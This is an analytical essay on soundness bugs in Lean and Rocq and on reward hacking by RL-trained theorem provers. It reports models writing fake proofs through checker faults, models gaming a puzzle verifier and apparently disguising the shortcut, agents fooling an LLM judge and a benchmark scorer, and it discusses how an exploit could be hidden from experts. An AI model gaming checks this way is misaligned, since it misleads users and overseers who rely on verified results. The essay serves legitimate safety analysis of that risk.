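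These figures also bear on Bailey's question about whether the hacking in the DeepSeek case had made the model worse or had only inflated its reported results. Here the hacking model produced 286 valid proofs, against 499 for the other version, after a similar amount of training from the same starting point. It may still have been able to prove some of the remaining theorems, but because it wrote fake proofs instead, its users would be no better off than if it couldn't.

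The repair was incomplete. Of the repaired model's 702 proofs that passed the older checks, 203 failed the new one. Sixteen steps may have been too few to undo what the model had learned by step 80, and a strict comparison may also reject some legitimate proofs. The harness also ran Lean 4.15, which still had the `apply?` fault. None of the nine patterns covers that fault, and a syntax tree doesn't show whether the theorem reached the kernel.

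### Noticing a hack during training

Meituan's researchers noticed the reward hacking because the pass rate jumped. A cheat that works on only a few theorems, as the `apply?` fault did, would barely raise the pass rate. GasStationManager said that, in general, current training rewards a model for breaking the proof checker, and nobody gets a notification when it succeeds.

One proposal is to plant *canaries*, statements that the developers know to be false, among the training problems. If a "proof" of one passes, the checker must be faulty. Developers can also include both a theorem and its negation and check whether the model "proves" both. Rute thought this would be harder with language models than with traditional provers, because a language model may not attempt a blatantly false statement. GasStationManager warned that if developers discard every model that a canary exposes, they may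 be left with models that have learned to avoid canaries.

Another idea is to have a language model read the proofs. GasStationManager gave the faulty miniF2F proof to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, without access to Lean, and both pointed to the `apply?` line. But they also rejected a proof that had passed the checkers, because they could not follow a dense chain of tactics. This was an informal test with models from early 2025.

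Ulusan and colleagues tested the same ability more systematically. Their benchmark has 250 pairs, each with a correct proof and an incorrect one, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it prefers the correct proof in both orders. Claude Opus 4.5 did this for 59.8% of the pairs, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B for 9.4%. Newer models may do better. The incorrect proofs were either rejected by Lean or not written in Lean, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well a model spots fake proofs that compile.

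### Why `native_decide` widens what must be trusted

Some statements can be settled by calculation. For example, a program can prove that 97 is prime by trying every possible divisor. Lean's `decide` tactic has the kernel carry out such a calculation from the logical definitions, which is slow. The `native_decide` tactic compiles the program to machine code and runs it. If the program returns "true", an axiom called `Lean.ofReduceBool` lets the proof use that answer without the kernel repeating the calculation.

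The trusted base then includes Lean's compiler, the C compiler behind it, and every faster replacement that a programmer has supplied for a function. Voss, in Rute's thread, counts hundreds of these replacements and thinks it very unlikely that all of them are correct. Lean tracks which axioms a result depends on, but not which replacements. Voss also recalls a recent bug in which the C compiler removed an infinite loop, which changed what a program did. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that known bugs in code generation and in the replacements have led to proofs of False. The string bug that Trail of Bits found was another such case.

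A harness that permits `native_decide` therefore lets a model earn rewards from compiler bugs as well as from proofs. Models already use the tactic. When GasStationManager ran a stricter checker on the published miniF2F solutions of Kimina-Prover, another Lean prover trained by reinforcement learning, all passed except 11, which used `native_decide`. GasStationManager examined one of the 11 with o3's help and found that it only counted the members of a small set. A sample outline in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* uses the tactic to compute that the least common multiple of 8 and 3 is 24. Neither use is a hack, but using `native_decide` this readily makes a model more likely to run into a compiler bug.

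Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that harnesses forbid the tactic or restrict it carefully. For mathematics, this has little downside beyond making some calculations slow. GasStationManager points out that it is less satisfactory for software, because someone who wants a guarantee about a running program has to trust the compiler anyway.

### Rewards that check too little

A verifier can also work as designed and still reward the wrong thing. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied this with logic puzzles instead of formal proofs. Each puzzle describes some trains and labels each one eastbound or westbound. The model must find a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier applies the rule to the listed trains and checks the resulting labels.

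A model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. To detect this, Helff and colleagues rename all the trains and cars and run the same answer again. The renaming breaks a list of names but not a rule about red cars.

Helff and colleagues found no such shortcuts in models trained without RLVR, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and many in RLVR-trained models such as GPT-5. GPT-5-mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all models, 40 shortcuts occurred in the easier ten of the 20 difficulty levels and 458 in the harder ten. The models with and without RLVR also differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't identify the cause. Helff and colleagues got better evidence by training two copies of one model, one rewarded by the original verifier and the other by the renaming test. In the first copy, a gap between the two scores opened midway through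 training and kept widening, while in the second it stayed near zero.

Some answers presented the list as a rule, using a long series of alternatives that each named one car. Helff and colleagues interpret this as pressure to conceal the shortcut. The evidence for that is weak, because a model that has learned both to write rules and to list names could produce the same text without concealing anything.

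This failure is the closest of the four to a misformalization, because the formal test checks only that an answer gives these trains the right labels, which is weaker than the task its designers intended. The evidence covers only one kind of puzzle, so the numbers don't apply to Lean, although the same mechanism could occur there.

Misformalizations are common in the Lean benchmarks themselves. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, which contain 10,318 problems, many of them duplicates. The checks raised 4,833 warnings. Most only flag a risk, such as a division without a guarantee that the divisor isn't zero. The checks certified a defect in 398 cases, for example with a counterexample, and 199 of these were axioms or placeholders in one benchmark, ProverBench.

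Some defects make a problem impossible to prove. In Lean, subtraction between natural numbers never goes below zero, so 9 − 12 is 0. One problem in the FormalMath benchmark asks for a proof that every number of the form a² + 1 also has the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive natural numbers. The number 2 has the first form, with a = 1, and in ordinary arithmetic it also has the second, with b = 3. But Lean computes 9 − 12 + 5 as 5, and no other b gives 2, so the formal statement is false.

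Other defects make a problem trivial. A combinatorics problem assumed that a repeating sequence had minimal period N. An early formal version expressed this as "no number below N is a period". Zero is below N, and shifting a sequence by zero places never changes it, so the assumption contradicted itself and any conclusion followed. A prover that finds such a contradiction gets full credit. The benchmark's maintainers have since corrected the problem. Outside the benchmarks, Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of a formal version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. That version was weaker than Erdős had intended, which nobody had noticed before.

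Statements that are impossible to prove lower a prover's score, while statements that are too weak raise it. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 impossible statements, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three of them and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two, up from none for both. Scores fell when they tested provers on a repaired version of ProofNet, a benchmark of textbook problems in which some statements had been too weak. A benchmark can contain both defects, so its overall pass rate may look reasonable even when many individual results are wrong.

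## Can AI systems find soundness bugs?

The provers in the last section earned false rewards through an editable file or a faulty tactic, so they didn't need to attack the kernel. In 2026 several people asked models to find kernel bugs, and by the end of August they had proofs of False in Rocq, Lean and two of Lean's independent checkers.

### Stérin's search in March 2026

In March 2026 Tristan Stérin had teams of agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, look for proofs of False in several proof checkers. The prompt gave the agents different roles and included hints from experts and lists of previously found bugs.

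Finding soundness bugs in a proof assistant suits an AI agent because success is easy to recognize. No correct checker accepts a proof of False, so the agent can write a file, run the checker, read the error message and try again without anyone grading its attempts. Fuzzers for SMT solvers, by contrast, need a way to determine the right answer to each formula.

| Program | Proofs of False |
|---|---|
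| Rocq | 7 |
| Lean's official kernel | 0 |
| nanoda | 2 |
| Lean4Lean | 1 |

The agents found other bugs too, but only these ten broke a checker completely. Rocq's list of critical bugs has grown by two or three entries a year since 2004, so seven is about three years' worth.

Two public advisories on bugs in Rocq's guard checker credit Stérin and Jonathan Brossard of the firm MOABI. One bug involves a function that passes itself as an argument. VulnCheck notes that proving a contradiction with it takes only ordinary definitions, with no tactics, axioms, plugins or unsafe settings. The VulnCheck advisory on the other bug, which involves functions that call one another, reports much the same. In both cases Rocq's command for listing a theorem's assumptions shows none, so a reader who relied on it would have seen nothing wrong with the proof. Rocq's developers fixed both bugs in version 9.2.0,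 released the same month.

The lists of past bugs probably helped. According to the Rocq Prover change log, version 9.1 (September 2025) had already fixed at least three inconsistencies in the guard checker. In one, the checker failed to examine some of a recursive function's arguments. That entry would have given readers a good idea of where to look next.

Seven proofs of False may also come from fewer than seven separate mistakes in the code. Version 9.2.0 closed three bug reports with a single change to how the guard checker treats arguments that stay the same in nested recursive functions.

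The table shows seven bugs in Rocq and none in Lean, but the agents didn't search the two systems on equal terms, because Stérin had better hints for Rocq. Rocq's kernel is also several times larger than Lean's.

His other caveat, that the model tended to judge real bugs unexploitable, matters more for Lean's zero. To prove False, an agent must notice that some code is wrong and then build an input on which the error produces a contradiction. If an agent notices a missing check but decides it can't be exploited, the bug doesn't appear in the table. Lean's zero may therefore leave out bugs that an agent saw and dismissed.

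Stérin's agents probably missed at least one bug in both the official Lean kernel and Lean4Lean. The missing check behind the Collatz "disproof" of July 2026 also affected Lean4Lean because, as de Moura explains, its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's. This suggests that the mistake is older than the port and was already there when the agents searched.

### What models found in Lean from July

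Four months later, Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in Lean's official kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The bug concerned *free variables*. In an argument that begins "let n be any number", n has a meaning only inside that argument, so the kernel has to reject a finished definition that still contains it. Lean's kernel checked for this in ordinary definitions and theorems, but not in *opaque* definitions, whose contents Lean hides from later proofs.

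A hostile metaprogram could use the gap to get a proof of False past the kernel. Lean 4.32.1, released on 22 July, fixed it (#14498). The practical danger was small, since such a metaprogram already had cruder ways to cheat, and people who checked untrusted proofs with comparator were safe. That doesn't weaken the bug as evidence of what a model can find. One kind of declaration lacked a check that two related kinds had, and a careful reader of the source code could have noticed this.

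In August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more ways to prove False, all found with the company's internal models. Two were in the kernel: the equality test whose results depended on the order of queries (#14806), and a check on projections (#14807). The third was the overflowing reference counter in the runtime (#14838). The release notes for version 4.34.0 (Lean, 2026) describe the work as "AI adversarial testing" and add that all three bugs need a deliberately constructed input. They pose little risk to someone who only compiles their own development.

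An OpenAI agent then built two distinct exploits from the equality bug. This was hard because the faulty cache gave no plainly false answer to start from, so the agent had to derive False from the way the answers changed. Stérin's agents were weak at this step of turning a known oddity into a proof, though the OpenAI agent had the advantage of starting from an issue that already identified where the fault was.

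A model can also find such a bug when nobody is looking for one. Trail of Bits found the string-slicing contradiction while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new code-review skill. *Who watches the watchers*, on kirancodes.me, reports that in April a Claude agent using fuzzers hit the heap overflow in Lean's runtime while testing a verified compression program.

In March, a team of AI agents found no soundness bugs in Lean's official kernel. By the end of August, people working with newer models had found several. Better models probably explain much of the difference, but the searchers, the instructions and the amount of effort also changed, and nobody has published a test in which only the model changed.

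### The fixes in Lean 4.33.0 and 4.34.0

Lean's developers listed 19 changes under the heading of kernel soundness in two successive releases, version 4.33.0 on 10 August and version 4.34.0 on 14 September. For version 4.33.0, they labelled each of twelve changes by whether it fixed a soundness bug (Lean, 2026).

| Type of change | 4.33.0 | 4.34.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness bug in the kernel | 4 | 2 |
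| Soundness bug in the module system or the runtime | 1 | 1 |
| Possible soundness bug | 1 | 0 |
| Hardening, or not known to be a soundness bug | 6 | 4 |

That makes eight confirmed soundness bugs, including Hulin's, which the developers had already fixed in a point release. The total excludes the string bug, which version 4.34.0 also fixed. The developers list that bug elsewhere because it was not in the kernel.

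The eight bugs varied in severity. Of the five in version 4.33.0, three could not affect anyone who used comparator. The other two could let a false theorem past comparator unless the user also ran a checker such as nanoda. One of these was the Collatz bug (#14577). In the other (#14613), the kernel failed to recognize that some universe-level expressions can simplify to Prop, the level where Lean keeps statements and their proofs. Lean applies special rules to Prop, such as treating any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so it has to identify Prop correctly.

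AI models had a part in at least five of the eight discoveries: Hulin's, the Collatz bug and Selsam's three. The release notes don't list who found the other three. The change numbers offer a clue, because Lean's developers assign them in order. The fix for the Collatz bug is #14577, and ten of the other changes in version 4.33.0 fall between #14607 and #14633. Three of those ten concern inductive types, as the Collatz bug did. The Collatz report seems to have prompted the developers to review the neighbouring code, find further gaps and add checks that nobody had yet shown to be necessary.

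Hulin's bug had a similar follow-up in #14607, a later change that adds more checks against free variables. The developers label it a possible soundness issue. One discovery can therefore account for several entries in a table like the one above.

### The claim about extension layers

In March 2026, the month of Stérin's search, de Moura claimed that Lean's bugs were only in extension layers. He is the chief architect at the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean.

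It could mean that the bugs lay outside the kernel. The table refutes that version, since six of the eight were in the kernel.

A more generous reading is that the core logic was sound and only the features added to it failed, such as nested inductive types, fast projections and large numbers. The evidence from early 2026 fits this reading fairly well. *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026), posted in January, presented a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A metaprogram gave the kernel a corrupted natural number, and Lean then accepted that the number was neither at most a certain bound nor above it. The bug was in the special support for numbers, which a minimal kernel would not have. Stérin's zero is also consistent with this reading.

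Some of the summer's bugs fit even this reading. The Collatz bug and #14616 both came from nested inductive types, and #14807 came from projections. Three others don't fit. One involved free variables in finished declarations, which any kernel has to keep out. Another involved universe levels, which belong to the core of the theory. The third was in the equality test, which runs in nearly every proof. The faulty cache in that test was an optimization, but if optimizations count as extension layers, not much of a practical kernel is left.

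De Moura's claim reasonably summarized the bugs people knew about in March, but it did not accurately describe those still undiscovered.

### How much the models did on their own

The published reports give little detail about how people and AI systems divided the work. Hulin found his bug "with the help of" a model, which could mean that he suspected the gap and asked the model to confirm it, or that the model found it alone by reading the kernel. Selsam's reports are similarly unclear, although Lean's developers attribute the two exploits to the agent. Stérin's prompt included roles, hints and lists of old bugs, so it contained a good deal of human knowledge about where kernels break.

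A public bug report may also have helped the model by accident. A week-old version of nanoda also accepted the proof in the Collatz repository, because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developer had only just fixed. Ramana Kumar, who published the proof, believes that the timing was a coincidence, but de Moura reports that Kumar cannot rule out that the model had seen the public report of the nanoda bug. A model with internet access can look up recent bug reports unprompted, and it is hard to tell from the outside whether it did so or found the bug itself.

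Lean's notes describe three successes by OpenAI's models, but not how many attempts the models made, how much computing they used or how many false alarms somebody had to sort through. To see why the number of attempts matters, suppose that one run in a thousand finds a soundness bug (the numbers here are invented). A researcher who can pay for 20 runs has a 98% chance of finding nothing, while a laboratory that makes 5,000 runs of the same model can expect about five hits. Someone who saw only the results could conclude that the laboratory had a far better model.

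Cost matters less for judging safety than for ranking models. If a large company can find proofs of False by spending heavily, the bugs are within reach of current AI, and the price will probably fall. But for someone deciding how far to trust Lean this year, a bug that a public model can find in an afternoon is very different from one that takes a data centre to find. The string bug turned up during a trial of a code-review skill, which suggests that some bugs can be found cheaply.

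*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong by two practitioners who sign as Max and Thomas, says it is unclear whether OpenAI found all of its bugs deliberately or discovered some because a model was reward hacking. The phrase "adversarial testing" suggests a deliberate search, but it doesn't establish that every bug was found that way.

### Getting worse or getting cleaner

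A burst of bug reports could mean that a kernel is deteriorating or that people are fixing years-old bugs. The age of each bug helps to distinguish the two.

Most of the bugs that can be dated look old. The string bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. VulnCheck lists every version of Rocq before 9.2.0 as affected by the first of Stérin's two catalogued bugs. The second is a kernel regression introduced in version 8.20. But a database may list all earlier versions as affected only because nobody traced the bug to its origin. For another Rocq bug, OSV's *CVE-2026-72704* (2026) lists all earlier versions as affected but marks the change that introduced the bug as unknown.

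Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix for the Collatz bug, has hypothesized that two unrelated bugs, in Lean and in nanoda, came to light so close together because models strong enough to find such bugs had become available. Neither program had suddenly become worse that month. Two bugs are not much to test the hypothesis on, but the later reports fit it.

Rocq's developers were already fixing guard-checker inconsistencies in 2025, before Stérin began his search. After it, two more bugs that allow a proof of False were reported in version 9.2.0, and the advisories credit Rocq developers with both. VulnCheck credits Yann Leray with a guard-checker bug that involves rewriting along an equality between types. Its fix was still awaiting approval at the end of August. The demonstration uses two extra axioms, but they are consistent with Rocq's logic, so the contradiction comes from the guard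 checker. VulnCheck credits Gaëtan Gilbert with the other bug, in which closing a module left universe checking switched off. The advisories don't record whether either developer used AI, but they show that Stérin's search, which produced seven proofs of False, had not found every bug in the guard checker, let alone in the whole kernel.

The method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake would also work for estimating how many bugs remain in a kernel. Two teams would search the same version without sharing notes. If one finds six bugs, the other finds five, and three are on both lists, then the first team found three-fifths of the second team's bugs. If it also found three-fifths of all the bugs, there are about ten in total. The teams have found eight of them between them, so about two remain. This estimate tends to be too low because both teams find the easy bugs first.

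The 2026 reports don't allow such an estimate, because Lean's developers fix bugs too quickly for a second team to rediscover them. They had a fix for the Collatz bug an hour after the report. The lack of overlap between Hulin's, Kumar's and Selsam's bugs is therefore little evidence of how many are left. Thomas, who reviews Lean metaprograms for a living, expects increasingly powerful AIs to discover more soundness bugs. No new proof of False in Lean's kernel appears to have become public in the three weeks after version 4.34.0, but that is far too short a time to test his prediction.

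Nobody seems to have published a comparable AI search of Isabelle, HOL Light or Agda, a proof assistant whose logic is related to Rocq's and Lean's. Isabelle and HOL Light have small kernels and good track records, and they may well hold up better under such a search than Rocq did. But Lean's official kernel also had a clean result in March. Until somebody uses agents to search the other systems as hard, a lack of reported soundness bugs in 2026 is weak evidence that they are sound.

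### Finding a bug and hiding it

All of these exploits were easy to recognize once someone looked. Reviewers of the Collatz proof, including Claude, could see that it was a cheat, and the string "proof" of Fermat's theorem had a telltale extra axiom. Nobody had tried very hard to disguise them. To get a false theorem believed, a model would also need to be good at disguising its exploit, and Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether a model will show that skill.

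Max wins the bet if, within a year of their post, an AI-written Lean proof passes comparator, attracts the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers, and goes at least 48 hours before anyone finds the flaw. Either a soundness bug or a subtle misformalization would count, so the bet tests whether AI can deceive people with a formal proof, not just whether it can find bugs.

Thomas, who took the other side, argues that exploits are brittle. When the malformed definition from the Collatz proof is written back out as ordinary source text, Lean's elaborator rejects it before it reaches the kernel. An exploit therefore has to get past the kernel and also look normal under every other inspection a suspicious expert might try. Exploits that depend on metaprogramming also usually need distinctive commands, which a text search can find.

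He is more worried about volume. Experts can audit a short file by hand, but a small exploit is harder to find in an enormous proof, and he notes that language models could easily produce 100 million lines. According to Trail of Bits, Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem already has 13 million lines of Lean.

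## Would an AI exploit a soundness bug without being asked?

Stérin told his agents to look for proofs of False. A model in training gets a different instruction, such as "prove this theorem", and the worry is that it will use a soundness bug anyway because doing so earns the reward. GasStationManager made the argument in 2025: with enough exploration, models will find a flaw in the proof checker, and they will exploit it if it helps them pass. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

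1. The checker has a soundness bug that the model can reach.
2. The model sometimes produces an input that triggers the bug.
3. The training process rewards the false accept.
4. Nobody notices before training continues or someone publishes the proof.
5. The habit persists or spreads to other tasks.

The first four are enough to produce a wrong proof that people believe. The fifth affects whether the model also becomes less trustworthy in other work.

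### A bug within reach

Training runs often use an old version of the checker. DeepSeek's harness ran Lean 4.9.0, according to Rute, and Meituan's ran 4.15. A model trained with a harness like these may be able to use published bugs that later versions fixed. The premise therefore doesn't depend on how many bugs remain undiscovered.

What the model is allowed to submit matters as much as the version of the proof assistant. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), even the Collatz bug, which could get past comparator, took a metaprogram to exploit. A harness that bans metaprograms would therefore have blocked that exploit, but it would not have stopped exploits of the two Rocq bugs that need only ordinary definitions.

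Developers can also fuzz the verifier before training a model, as *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes, instead of diagnosing afterwards what the model learned to exploit. The paper's examples include code graders that run only the visible tests, or that accept a program's printed output as evidence that it works. These faults are much shallower than a missing check in a kernel. The method would probably have exposed Meituan's editable file, but it is less likely to find a bug like Lean's faulty equality cache.

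The premise is easy to accept for an old version of Lean that processes whatever file the model writes, but for a current version that accepts only plain proofs, it is a guess about bugs nobody has found yet.

### How rare is too rare?

A model has to find a loophole before it can earn a reward from it, so "any" is too strong in Ammanamanchi and colleagues' claim that provers "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward".

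Suppose that each attempt has probability p of triggering the bug, and that the attempts are independent. One attempt misses the bug with probability 1 − p, and all N attempts miss it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance that at least one attempt triggers it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

A training run might make eight attempts at each of 12,500 theorems and go through the whole set 100 times, which is ten million attempts. The result then depends heavily on p:

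| Chance per attempt (p) | Expected triggers in ten million attempts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.01 | 1% |

There seems to be no published estimate of p for any kernel bug, so the top row does not settle the question. If an exploit needs three unusual choices, and a model makes each of them independently one time in a thousand, p is one in a billion and the run will probably never trigger the bug. The `apply?` fault needed only a common tactic and a mismatch of universe levels. Selsam's three bugs need deliberately constructed inputs, so their p is presumably far smaller for a model that is only trying to prove theorems.

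The formula also assumes that attempts are independent and that p stays constant. Successive attempts by one model tend to resemble each other, so if the model never writes a certain kind of definition, ten million attempts may be no more likely than ten to trigger a bug that depends on it. The formula can also underestimate the risk when a model reasons about the checker. Once the model notices a missing check, it can aim every later attempt at the gap, and p might rise from practically zero to one in ten.

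There is a little evidence of models not cheating when they had a motive to. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes an AI agent that worked on a Lean library for statistical learning theory. Three of the statements it had to prove were false, and nobody had realized. One used a rectangle as an upper bound for the area under a curve, which is only valid if the curve doesn't rise above the rectangle. The agent didn't fake a proof, but kept reporting `sorry` and proposed increasingly drastic restructuring until a person found counterexamples. However, a model that cheated on half of all such statements would still have a one-in-eight chance of cheating on none of the three. The agent was also working on a library, not making millions of rewarded attempts.

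### What one false accept does to the training

Many developers train with *group-relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same problem. As Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, set out, each attempt gets the score

(its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

A positive score makes the model more likely to repeat the attempt, and a negative score makes it less likely to. If every attempt gets the same reward, all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

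Take a statement that has no proof, and eight attempts at it. Normally all eight fail and nothing happens. Now suppose that one attempt triggers a soundness bug and gets a reward of 1. The average is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is about 0.331:

- The false accept scores (1 − 0.125) ÷ 0.331, or about +2.65.
- Each honest failure scores (0 − 0.125) ÷ 0.331, or about −0.38.

This problem reinforces only the exploit, and the update also makes the model less likely to repeat its seven honest attempts. The exploit's score is high because only one of the eight attempts succeeded. If four of eight attempts at an ordinary theorem succeed, each success scores only +1.

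On a provable theorem the exploit has competition. Plyusov and colleagues studied how training can neglect rare correct solutions, and their calculation carries over to exploits, since the algorithm cannot tell a false accept from a real proof. Let μ be the chance that an attempt passes for any reason, and τ the chance that it passes through the exploit. The probability that a group of N attempts changes the model without containing the exploit is

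(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

With eight attempts, μ at one half and τ at one in a million, this comes to 99.2%, so nearly every group reinforces only real proofs. In the simplified model that Plyusov and colleagues analyse, some of the added probability can come from passing answers that weren't in the group, so a rare exploit could become even rarer. If a statement is unprovable, however, the exploit is the only way to pass. Then μ equals τ and the formula gives zero, so every group that changes the model contains the exploit. The risk therefore depends on how many unprovable statements are in the training set, and the defects that Ammanamanchi and colleagues found in Lean benchmarks suggest there can be quite a few.

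The figures +2.65 and −0.38 use the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of attempts, as *PearlVLA* (2026) does in work on robot control. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) divides by one less than that number, which would change the figures only slightly, to +2.47 and −0.35.

Whether an honest attempt can earn any reward matters much more. In *h1* (2026), the Lean prover's prompt includes a warning that a statement may be false, and the model can submit a proof of the negation instead. If one of eight attempts disproves the statement and another exploits a bug, both score +1.73 and the other six score −0.58. Training then reinforces the honest answer as strongly as the exploit, and a model that gets good at disproofs will soon produce far more disproofs than exploits. This doesn't help when a statement is true but too hard for the model to prove.

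A large score doesn't guarantee that the model learns much, either. A group of attempts produces a signal only if its rewards differ, and *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) gives the probability that they are all identical. With a one-in-a-million success rate and eight attempts per group, only about eight groups in a million would produce any signal. The run in the table above has 1.25 million groups, so about ten would contain a false accept. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) points out that updates are noisiest when successes are this rare, since each update rests on one or two lucky attempts. Ten such updates among a million others could have little effect, or each could make the next more likely until the exploit is common.

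*Gaia2* (2026) reports that an AI agent learned to exploit its verifier during training, though nobody had asked it to. The verifier used a language model to judge some of the agent's actions. The agent began putting strings resembling increasingly complex code into those actions, which overwhelmed the judge and caused false accepts.

The phrase "increasingly complex" suggests gradual improvement, which is a reason for caution about applying this to Lean. A slightly confusing string may fool a language model now and then, so training can improve on it step by step, but a kernel exploit that almost works is rejected and earns a reward of zero. Without partial rewards to guide it towards a proof of False, a model would have to find one by luck, by reasoning or from something it has read.

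### Whether anyone would notice

Random spot checks are nearly useless for finding rare false accepts. If three million of the ten million attempts pass and ten of those are false accepts, a reviewer who reads 1,000 accepted proofs at random has about a 0.3% chance of seeing one.

Some developers check every success instead. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training on programming tasks in which a model-based judge examined each submission that passed the tests, and successful hacks got zero reward. In the example with eight attempts, all eight would then get zero reward, so the model would learn nothing from the exploit. Other judges investigated tasks that no attempt had solved, to find out whether each task was hard or broken. In a Lean training set, that could remove many of the unprovable statements on which only an exploit can succeed.

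Under GRPO, a lone success among seven failures has the most influence on the model, so developers could send only those proofs to a second checker or a slow, careful reviewer. Many will be real proofs of hard theorems, but there would be far fewer to check than if developers rechecked every success.

However, a model can learn to exploit the judge too. Exploits that get past both the kernel and the judge are still rewarded, while cruder ones are not, so training favours those that look most like legitimate mathematics. GasStationManager proposed also training the judge, using a *proper scoring rule*, which gives a model the highest average reward when it reports its true confidence. To apply the rule, developers need to know which proofs are valid. They can't rely on the checker whose faults they are trying to detect, so they would need planted false statements or a better checker.

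Publishing a proof brings more scrutiny, but people can read only so much. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It has about 17 million lines of Lean, more than any human could digest, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two Lean organizations certified it about a day later with the help of several checkers. For a proof this long, whether anyone notices an exploit depends almost entirely on the checkers and on tools that search the file for oddities.

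### Whether the habit lasts

The evidence on whether exploits persist comes from exploits of the harness and of a language-model judge. Gaia2's developers added a check on the style of the agent's output, which prevented further reward hacking in their experiments. Repairing the reward in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* also suppressed the cheating, though not completely. So models do unlearn exploits that no longer earn reward, at least when the new check covers them.

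Patching the kernel likewise removes the reward for only one exploit, and the model may still tend to look for others. Max, one of the two practitioners behind the bet described in the last section, fears a worse outcome. He and Thomas argue in their introduction that a model trained to defeat both Lean's kernel and the laboratory's monitoring could probably fool many people as well. This is plausible but untested, because no known model has had such training.

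Current agents can attack a scorer without being asked. Redwood Research reported that in the July 2026 incident that ended in the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents worked together on ways to fool a benchmark's automated scorer. The incident doesn't show that training on proofs causes such behaviour in other tasks.

An experiment could test whether an AI would exploit a soundness bug without being asked. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* mentions Countdown-Code, an environment by Khalifa and colleagues that separates the reward a model receives from a measure of whether it did the task. Researchers could do the same for Lean by rewarding a model with an old, faulty kernel and secretly scoring it with the patched one. If the model learned to exploit the old kernel, they could give it programming tasks with weak tests and compare its behavior with that of a copy trained on the patched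 kernel from the start.

### What Max and Thomas are betting on

In September 2026 Max and Thomas published their bet on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-written proof will pass comparator and survive 48 hours of expert attention. The loser will give $256 to the Bail Project if Max wins, or to the National Immigrant Justice Center if Thomas wins.

Max is not a Lean expert, but he has worked in security and, for about eight years, in formal methods. He reasons that AI companies are under financial pressure to train on tasks that a computer can check, that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat, and that the same will happen with Lean. His security work has taught him not to rely on guarantees. The Rowhammer attack, for example, exploits the physics of memory chips to change the data stored in them, which breaks assumptions that any proof about the software relies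 on.

Thomas agrees that some models will cheat, but he doubts that they could keep it hidden. He points out that exploits are brittle, and that a proof that passes comparator has gone through an export file that cannot run code, so an expert can safely load it into a fresh copy of Lean and examine every definition. The malformed definition in the Collatz "disproof" caused an error when someone tried to display it in Lean's interactive viewer. Thomas admits that his analysis barely covers misformalizations, where nothing in the proof would look odd.

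So their disagreement is about whether experts would notice. The bet doesn't test whether a model would cheat unasked, since its terms don't exclude a proof that somebody requested as a stunt. Max and Thomas say a win for Max would signal serious misalignment, but that follows only if nobody requested the exploit. The bet can also miss the outcome Max fears most, because if a false proof fools everyone until the deadline, Thomas will appear to have won.

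The parties could also disagree about the 48 hours. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard 2026) reports that three days passed between the release of the Collatz "disproof" and the identification of the kernel bug behind it. Yet people who reviewed the proof could tell it was a cheat. The parties would have to agree on when expert attention begins and on whether recognizing a bad proof is enough or someone has to find the fault.

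Thomas seems to have the better side of the bet. For Max to win, several unlikely things have to happen in one year, including the appearance of a proof important enough to attract experts and subtle enough to occupy them for two days. Max's best chance is probably a subtle misformalization, which would give us no information about Lean's kernel.

### Do Breitner and de Moura disagree?

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) calls the worry about sneaky agents "theoretical". As of December, Breitner had not seen an agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless explicitly asked to, only publicity stunts in which a person made the agent look sneaky. De Moura, however, said in March 2026 that AI companies' systems sometimes cheat by exploiting implementation bugs.

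Taken literally, the two statements contradict each other, and the evidence supports de Moura's. Without being asked to, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 used a bug in Lean to make unproved theorems appear proved.

But Breitner's remark comes in a passage about kernel bugs, and he describes an agent that chooses to exploit one because writing the real proof would take more effort. DeepSeek's model used a fault outside the kernel and may have mistaken the bad step for legitimate reasoning. If "implementation bugs" includes faults like that one, de Moura can be right about Lean as a whole and Breitner about its kernel.

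They may also have different evidence. Breitner reports what he has seen, and de Moura may have heard from companies about incidents they never published. But both work on Lean, so it would be a little surprising if de Moura knew of an unprompted kernel exploit and Breitner had heard nothing about it nine months later. A report of an incident would have to identify the system, the version of Lean, the bug and the instructions the model received to count as a counterexample to Breitner.

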